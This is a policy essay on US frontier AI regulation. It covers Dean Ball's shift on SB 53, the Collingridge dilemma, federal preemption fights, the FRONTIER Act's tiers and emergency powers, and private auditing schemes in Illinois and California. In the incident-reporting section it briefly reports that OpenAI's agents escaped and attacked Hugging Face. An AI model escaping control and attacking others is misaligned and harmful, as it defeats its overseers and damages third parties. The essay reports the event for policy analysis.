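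By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Ball used o1 a little and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was "well within sight". The dangers no longer seemed so distant or speculative to him, and a year later he supported SB 53. He says he was slightly too optimistic about the new method at first, but he has not returned to his old position.

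Ball had other reasons for changing his mind besides the new models. He says that he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better, and SB 53 also asked less of developers than SB 1047 had. His account does not show how much each reason mattered. But he had asked for better evidence of danger and changed his mind when he thought it had arrived, which is some defence against the charge that people who want to wait will keep waiting whatever the evidence.

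The timing is less reassuring, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, more than 15 months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Ball correctly observes that no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a disaster with a 5 per cent chance of happening in a given year will usually not happen that year, so the delay could have been a mistake even though it did no harm.

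### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. A society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what it will do. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits depend on it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Ball emphasises the early ignorance, while Wiblin emphasises the later loss of control. Ball also fears lock-in, which complicates the dilemma because a law can become as entrenched as the technology it governs. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

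History suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found that rules usually arrived late but caught up. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new industrial process may emit pollutants that scientists already understand. Similarly, governments don't need to predict the future of AI to know that a pandemic would be terrible, or that somebody would need biological materials to start one.

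Nuclear power was different, because engineers could not work out every way a reactor might fail. They compensated with several layers of protection, and governments could supervise the few organisations that ran the reactors. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Parson puts the expected deaths from its radiation at zero. He concedes that the industry may have more precautions than it needs, which is Andreessen's complaint.

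Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies with large facilities build the most capable models. But it lacks the broad political agreement on strict control that made nuclear power easier to regulate. Parson lists AI among the hardest technologies to regulate, because a single name covers so many different activities and risks.

He also warns that letting rules catch up works only when nature will not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. Safety advocates object to waiting for the same reason. When delay is too dangerous, he recommends acting on incomplete knowledge, with controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He accepts that this would give technical experts more authority. Many accelerationists would find that hard to accept, because officials with the discretion to correct a rule could also extend it.

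### An illustration of the trade-off

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether legislators can undo a mistake. All the numbers are imaginary. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm. An early rule would reduce the expected harm by 20 per cent, and a later one would come too late to help. The expected benefit of acting early is then:

0.05 × 1,000 × 0.20 = 10

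Complying with the rule costs 2 units. There is also a 50 per cent chance that the rule is a bad one, which does another 30 units of damage if it persists but none if legislators repeal it. If they have only a 10 per cent chance of repealing a bad rule, the expected cost of acting early is:

2 + (0.50 × 0.90 × 30) = 15.5

The cost is greater than the benefit, so it is better to wait. But if the chance of repeal is 80 per cent, the cost falls:

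2 + (0.50 × 0.20 × 30) = 5

Acting is now the better choice. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the chance of repeal is about 47 per cent.

Someone who thought the catastrophe twice as likely would put the benefit at 20 and act even if the chance of repeal were only 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about everything that might go wrong with a law and still disagree about whether to pass it. Years of discussion have done little to settle how large the risk is. Legislators have more influence over how easily they can correct a law, so it makes sense for both sides to focus on that.

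But the calculation assumes that legislators repeal only bad rules. If a good rule also had an 80 per cent chance of being repealed before it did any good, the expected benefit of acting early would fall from 10 to 2. That is less than the 3 units of expected damage from bad rules, so waiting would again be better. Repeal can be indiscriminate, as it was when Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers along with the rest of the order.

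### Rules that are easier to change

The simplest way to reduce lock-in is to give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses after a few years unless legislators renew it. This is attractive to someone with Ball's worries because the rule's supporters, not its critics, would have to win the next vote. But good rules can lapse too, and Congress has found it so hard to agree on AI legislation that an expiry date in a federal law might amount to a repeal date. Companies might also delay spending on compliance if they expected the law to lapse. An expiry date would work better if officials had to publish evidence of the law's effects before the vote, including lessons from incident reports.

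A legislature can also let officials adjust a threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. An American agency would find it harder to change thresholds this way. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that US judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and that they now expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore be wise to state explicitly any power it gives an agency to change the definition of a frontier model.

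Accelerationists might accept such a power if officials could use it only to exempt more companies. That limit would be bad for safety advocates, who expect that officials will need to cover more companies because better training methods can make smaller models dangerous.

Duties could also depend on what a model can do. A law might, for instance, require stronger security only after tests show that a model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on such capabilities. This kind of rule suits a disagreement about the future because the extra duty never applies if the accelerationists are right and the dangerous capability never appears, while legislators do not have to rush through a new law if the safety advocates are right.

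The weakness of rules triggered by test results is that capabilities are hard to measure, as Anthropic found when its tests of biological knowledge were inconclusive. A developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly if a worrying result would bring new obligations. Computation is a cruder measure, but CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that governments can define and verify it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A sensible law could use computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what else their developers must do.

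*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes applying the rules to large AI developers, whatever models they build. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball suggested covering any company that had spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced AI in the previous year or two. Large companies already track their research spending, and they have little reason to understate it because it reduces their taxes. Such a rule would still apply if continual learning replaced today's training methods. Ball compares it to bank supervision, in which officials look at how the whole business operates because its products change constantly.

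A spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous model, much as SB 53's revenue test does. This gap would matter more as development became cheaper. Supervising a whole company also requires more judgement than checking whether it has published a document. Ball's proposal thus protects against an outdated definition of a frontier model, but it increases the danger that other interests will take over the regulator. He would reduce that danger by giving much of the work to private bodies overseen by government. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, he regards this arrangement as transitional.

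### Toner's dynamist approach

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, tried to address the accelerationists' concern from the safety side in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025). She borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which favours "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, over "stasis", in which authorities try to control change. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates hostile to technology or afraid of risk. But she agrees that some of the advocates' ideas are "stasist", including the preference for having only a few leading AI projects and the brief campaign in 2023 for licences to train frontier models. Two workshops she helped to organise that August concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at that time.

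She also argues that anyone who values dynamism should worry about advanced AI, because people could not experiment or compete freely in a world run by AI systems, by a few people who used AI to seize power, or by a government that took control of everything to prevent those outcomes. Safety advocates and accelerationists can therefore both judge a rule by whether it leaves people able to try things and correct their mistakes.

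Postrel's dynamist rules protect criticism and competition, and let people act on their own knowledge and make enforceable commitments. They also apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, and provide a framework for creating competing, more specific rules. Toner finds that transparency and whistleblower protection fit these principles well because they help outsiders judge and criticise a company. Independent audits fit too, since they make a company's promises more credible. Such measures also ease Collingridge's dilemma by giving legislators information about a technology while it is still fairly easy to change.

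Postrel also wants commitments to be "enduring", which conflicts with making rules easy to reverse. Companies cannot plan around a law that might change every year, and employees will not report a danger if their legal protection may soon lapse. An expiry date therefore makes more sense for a compute threshold, which is likely to become outdated, than for whistleblower protections.

Toner does not claim to have a solution for dangers that arrive before anyone understands them. She generally supports open-weight models because they let many more people use, test and study AI. But she would require some "precautionary friction" before a developer releases a frontier model's weights.

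## Should a federal law override state rules on frontier AI?

When a state passes a bad law on frontier models, it can amend the law, and in the meantime other states can try something different. If a federal law overrides the state laws and turns out to be flawed, only Congress can fix it. But developers usually release the same model across the country, so a bad law in California can also affect people in other states. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed several ways to limit state AI laws. The proposals differ in which laws they would displace and in what developers would have to do in return.

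### Ceilings and floors

Illinois has a law that requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year. Of the three states that regulate these developers, it alone requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress passed a law that required no audits, the effect on Illinois would depend on the kind of preemption. Under ceiling preemption, states may not require more than federal law does, so Illinois would have to drop its audits. Under floor preemption, federal law sets only a minimum, so Illinois could keep them. The choice between them makes no difference if the federal rule is at least as strict as every state's.

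Courts can also find that a federal law displaces state law even if Congress never said so, either because the two conflict or because federal rules leave no room for state rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thinks one of the rival federal bills could displace state law merely by having agencies help develop voluntary best practices.

### Overrides without safety rules

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 included no federal standard to replace them, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House's task force on AI, later called it a "messaging amendment". MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that he told an industry conference he had been "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said its supporters had only wanted the federal government to go first and define which subjects belonged to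 the states. That may be true, but the text would have blocked state laws for a decade even if Congress never defined those subjects.

Republican leaders tried again that November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Trump urged him on. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which replied that it wanted national protections "as a regulatory floor". The second attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

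Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

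The White House also opposed one state's bill before it could become law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had proposed a bill requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

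Any later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump revoked Biden's. On 20 March 2026 the White House therefore published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, by the blogger Tree of Woe, describes what appears to be this framework. The first of its seven parts calls for age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June the White House and Republican senators began work on a package that combined preemption with bills on children's online safety and on unauthorised digital copies of people. Protecting children and performers might win votes for preemption, but it would not address the concerns of people who mainly fear catastrophe.

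### The June 2026 draft

Meanwhile, Obernolte was trying to trade preemption for safety rules. According to LawAI, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

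For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy. Trahan's office said the draft would override a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. It also said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

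In return, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish risk frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and undergo an audit every six months. The draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the override and the developers' duties would both have expired after three years. If Congress then did nothing, regulation would have returned to the states.

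The draft pleased few people. Two technology trade groups supported it, but the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to overriding state laws. Leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Brad Carson, the head of the advocacy group ARI, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling".

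In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the override to challenge many kinds of state law in court. Their worry was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. A state ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm, for example, seems to regulate use, but if a company could comply only by training its model differently, its lawyers could argue that the ban regulates development.

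### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft. Most of it went into eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Obernolte introduced that bill on 23 July, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, the month of the earlier draft.

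The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Those in the higher tiers must also carry out the duties of the lower ones.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
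| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion, and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards at least every six months |

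The spending test resembles the one Dean Ball proposed. It would cover a start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on its models and earned $60 million. California treats such a company as a small developer because its revenue is below $500 million. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. That would fix a weakness of SB 53, which lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets developers promise as little as they like on each.

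The auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer and would see unredacted documents. The developer would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days. The verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

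The FRONTIER Act would give every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Unlike SB 53, the Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report that its agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Both measures cap penalties at $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

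### Emergency orders

Most of the FRONTIER Act is procedural, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither California's law nor New York's gives anyone this power.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order on the last day, the restriction could continue until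 day 135, after which only a new finding could extend it. Anyone who defied an order would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years.

Accelerationists have good reason to look closely at this power. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before it became final, so a company might lose the use of its main model for six weeks before a judge heard the case. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster on a certain scale. Read literally, the definition therefore includes a present risk of a distant disaster, and a cautious Secretary could apply it to any model with dangerous capabilities.

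But the same section would protect developers from less formal pressure. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. ARI claims that the administration already blocks releases on unspecified criteria. LawAI considers it a serious problem for the government to use legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. Someone who believes this is already happening could prefer a written power with deadlines and a hearing, even if they would rather the government had no power at all. Officials could still act against a company for another stated reason, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

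### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause is narrower than the override in the June draft, which covered all state laws on model development. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, since its purpose is not to reveal catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, including the nuisance law under which California sued OpenAI.

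However, the FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date. It covers fewer subjects than the June draft's override, but section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. For example, the bill would require nothing of a developer whose model falls just below 10^26 operations but could help someone make a biological weapon, and no state could make that developer publish its safety tests or submit to an audit. The bill would also not require an audit of a frontier developer that had spent less than $1 billion, and no state could require one.

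The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them, so the gap could grow but could not shrink without a new law. Each increase would exempt some companies from federal duties, and states still could not impose their own. The sponsors say the thresholds should cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but officials could not lower them to do so if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous.

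The word "new" may also cause disputes, because a state could argue that a duty it imposed in 2025 is not new, even though the sponsors clearly meant to displace existing laws. The bill would leave the states some part in enforcement, since their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for penalties. But the US attorney general could suspend a state's case by suing over the same violation, and might then settle on lenient terms.

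Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits but objected to its preemption language and its lack of any channel for whistleblowers (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). California's whistleblower protections would probably stand, because they fall outside the three areas the act would preempt.

### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats won control of both houses, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It replaces the override in section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte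 had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Obernolte has said that states should be "laboratories of democracy", but not in interstate commerce, which he would reserve for the federal government. A federal floor would let states experiment there too. It would also give companies very little relief, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rule on every point. A developer that reports incidents to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day limit, so it would gain almost nothing if Congress abolished the longer limit.

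Under a floor, someone must also decide which law is more protective, which can be unclear. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers any loss of control. A court could compare the laws' deadlines separately from the incidents they cover, and let the state keep its shorter deadline for deaths. Or it could compare the two laws as a whole and strike down the state's. Trahan had not released the bill's wording by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was unclear how she would handle such cases.

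### The cost of differing state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. Democrats make this argument too. Scott Peters of California, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praises its uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

The best-known figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 he estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws and become more productive as a result. If the extra revenue were half as large, the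 total would fall to about $320 billion, and with no extra revenue it would be about $39 billion.

The CCIA estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is of little use in judging the narrower override in the FRONTIER Act. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have laws on frontier developers, and those laws place their main duties on a few very large companies. A hospital or bank using a chatbot does not have to write a safety framework for California. State frontier laws could slow adoption indirectly, by delaying models or raising their price, but no one has shown that SB 53 does either.

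California's and New York's laws currently differ little, since New York borrowed much of its text from California. Compliance would cost more if other states added their own definitions, and especially if several required separate audits of the same model. A federal law could prevent this by making states accept one another's audits, while still letting them require more than Congress does.

### States as places to experiment

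Carson calls state lawmakers a "backstop" that has protected families while Congress stalled. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that state experiments are valuable. Its quarterly summaries of internal risk first appeared in SB 53, and its 72-hour deadline and registration system closely follow New York's. Congress would have had far fewer state rules to draw on if the moratorium had passed in 2025.

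State laws work best as experiments when other states can compare the results with their own, and frontier AI makes that difficult. A new school curriculum affects the state's own pupils, but a change to what OpenAI must do before it releases a model affects everyone who uses that model, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Voters elsewhere also have no say over Californian legislators, which was part of Sriram Krishnan's complaint about the safety groups. States can still learn from one another which duties are workable, such as whether companies manage to file reports on time, but they can learn much less about whether the rules reduce catastrophic risk.

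### Two kinds of lock-in

Ball cited the risk of lock-in to argue against passing ambitious laws early. Safety advocates now make the same argument against a federal ceiling on state rules. Carson objects that a ceiling would stop states from dealing with new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology", and a permanent one would do so until Congress repealed it.

Each side is right about a flaw in the other's preferred approach. If federal law sets a ceiling, a rule that is too weak stays weak in every state until Congress changes it. If it sets a floor, states can strengthen a weak rule but cannot relax a strict one, and the most demanding state may in effect set the rules for the whole country.

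The June draft dealt with this better than either version of its successor, because both its override of state rules and its duties on developers would have expired. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who praised the draft for keeping Congress "engaged as this technology continues to evolve". But ARI opposed the June draft and preferred the FRONTIER Act, whose override is permanent, so it evidently cared more about what a federal law covers than how long it lasts. A workable compromise might let the override expire but keep the duties in place. Companies would then have uniform rules for a few years, and would need to persuade Congress that the federal standard was good enough to justify renewing the override.

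### Leicht's bargain

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, proposed a different trade before the 2026 midterm elections. Safety advocates would get narrow but strong federal rules for frontier models. Accelerationists would get selective preemption that covered frontier safety and other subjects where differing state laws seemed likely to be a burden. Ball had suggested a similar deal that would make SB 53 federal law. Leicht thought this offered safety advocates too little, because they already had SB 53. He wanted to add at least light testing before release or a minimal form of entity-based regulation.

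His reasoning is mostly about political power. He expected that as AI began to affect jobs and children, unions, child-safety groups and populists in both parties would take over the subject, leaving both older camps with little influence. He warned safety advocates not to read too much into the defeat of the moratorium. Unions and child-safety groups could easily join them against a ban that threatened laws each group valued, but had no reason to defend a clause on frontier models if a legislator offered to drop it to win a few more votes. He thought accelerationists should make a deal while they were still strong.

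Leicht's analysis of coalitions is convincing, but under his bargain the two camps would trade away state laws that mattered mainly to others, such as workers or consumers, for safety rules those people had not asked for. He also wanted the talks to start in private, so that groups would not anger their allies over a deal that might collapse. Much legislation is written this way, but opponents of SB 1047 were outraged to find that a small network had shaped the bill before they knew about it, and the groups that Leicht would exclude from the talks might react the same way.

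Leicht told both accelerationists and safety advocates that their terms would get worse if they waited. His forecast has held up better for accelerationists. The June draft was fairly close to the bargain he proposed, with broad preemption in exchange for audits, and much of the coalition he described rejected it. In July the sponsors offered safety advocates a narrower override and emergency powers that Leicht had not thought necessary, and in November Trahan offered them a federal floor. Leicht had also seen no obvious way for frontier safety to become a bigger political issue, but two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill to make developers maintain a kill switch. None of these better offers has become law, however, and Leicht could fairly say that a modest statute in 2026 would have been worth more than a stronger proposal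 that exists only in outline.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. LegiScan lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it. In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the June draft might be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But by the start of December, his co-author was rewriting the central bill without his agreement.

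Rep. Ted Lieu wants his AI kill-switch bill passed before this Congress ends, and is drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress has set a "reasonable standard", but would reject a ceiling. Some other members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence.

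Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then be able to hold a House vote on a bill that sets minimum federal standards and lets states go further. But as Obernolte pointed out early in 2026, any substantial law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats there, so they will need at least four Republican votes to pass such a bill, and then Trump's signature.

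## Could independent auditors take the place of detailed government rules?

While Congress argued over which level of government should regulate frontier developers, Illinois and California passed laws on private auditors, who might do part of the regulating. Dean Ball wants private bodies to do much of this work, and so do many safety groups he opposed over SB 1047, though for different reasons. Neither state has fully adopted the idea yet.

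### How a market for regulation would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and again in 2023, after he co-founded Anthropic. They thought legislatures lacked the knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation left companies answerable to nobody. Under their proposal, governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms.

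Suppose a law says that no frontier model may give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, but does not say how to test for this. Private firms would apply for licences by showing that their methods could detect such a model. Each developer would choose and pay a licensed firm, or verifier, to inspect its models and safeguards. The verifier would demand any necessary changes before certifying the developer. Officials would audit the verifiers, perhaps by retesting some certified models, and withdraw the licence of any firm that had been careless or lenient.

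These verifiers would write the detailed rules as well as check compliance, whereas an ordinary auditor only checks whether a company has followed somebody else's rules. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would lead verifiers to invent better and cheaper tests. Verifiers could also replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law, which would ease Ball's worry about lock-in.

Independent verification appeals to people who distrust a central regulator because a developer could leave a slow or unreasonable verifier for another, but could not leave a government office with the same faults. People who distrust companies' promises would get an outsider who can read the company's records, and a certificate that the company cannot award itself. But requiring the certificate for release would turn the scheme into licensing.

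### Ball's version

Like the sponsors of SB 1047, Ball does not think it is enough to hold the final user responsible for a catastrophe, as he told 80,000 Hours. In a 2025 paper on private governance, he proposed letting developers opt in to supervision by government-authorised private bodies. In return, developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

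Ball models this supervision on the confidential oversight of banks. Bank examiners in the United States read internal records, question staff and keep most of their findings secret. By issuing a "matter requiring attention", they can tell a bank to correct a weak practice without finding that the bank has broken the law. An AI verifier with this power might notice that a developer was checking only a small sample of its agents' activity and tell the developer to check more, even if no agent had misbehaved and no law set a minimum.

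Private warnings suit a field in which nobody is sure what good practice is. Companies may also be more candid with an examiner who will not publish their mistakes or fine them. But outsiders cannot see whether a company has acted on a warning. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them. A verifier could reduce this danger by publishing how many warnings each developer had left unresolved and for how long, while keeping the technical details private.

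### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported it. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028.

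The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the main section of the Illinois act, which includes a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit can reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But like SB 53, the act sets no minimum standard, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Illinois has added an audit to rules much like California's rather than trying to replace those rules.

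The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the models. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The act expressly entitles officials only to a redacted copy, which will make it harder for them to judge whether the auditor did a good job.

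An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To avoid duplicating any future federal rules, Illinois lets developers comply with a federal regime instead if the state's emergency management agency decides it is at least as strict, including on audits.

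### California's voluntary verifiers

California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, took their final form on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 was originally close to Ball's 2025 proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises the bill's successive drafts, shows that the attorney general would at first have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from any that fell short. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

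Legislators later removed that presumption. By June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a higher one for best practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes a letter from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, that described the plan much as Hadfield and Clark might have. The state would set outcomes, and independent experts would verify that AI systems achieved them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not possibly have the expertise to judge standards for everything from hospitals to banks. It also feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory in practice.

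The final act has no commission and no state-written standards. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must decide by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organisations" and when to suspend them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent and independent. California has kept government approval of verifiers from the earlier design but dropped government-set goals for them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". The Senate approved an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final amendments 37 to 0.

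The only remaining liability protection is a sentence making an audit under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This probably changes little, since American courts already tend to let defendants show that they followed accepted practice. It could even hurt a developer, because a claimant could cite an unfavourable audit or ask why the developer never had one. The Chamber therefore has some reason to fear that the scheme would become compulsory in practice, although that depends on how judges and juries react.

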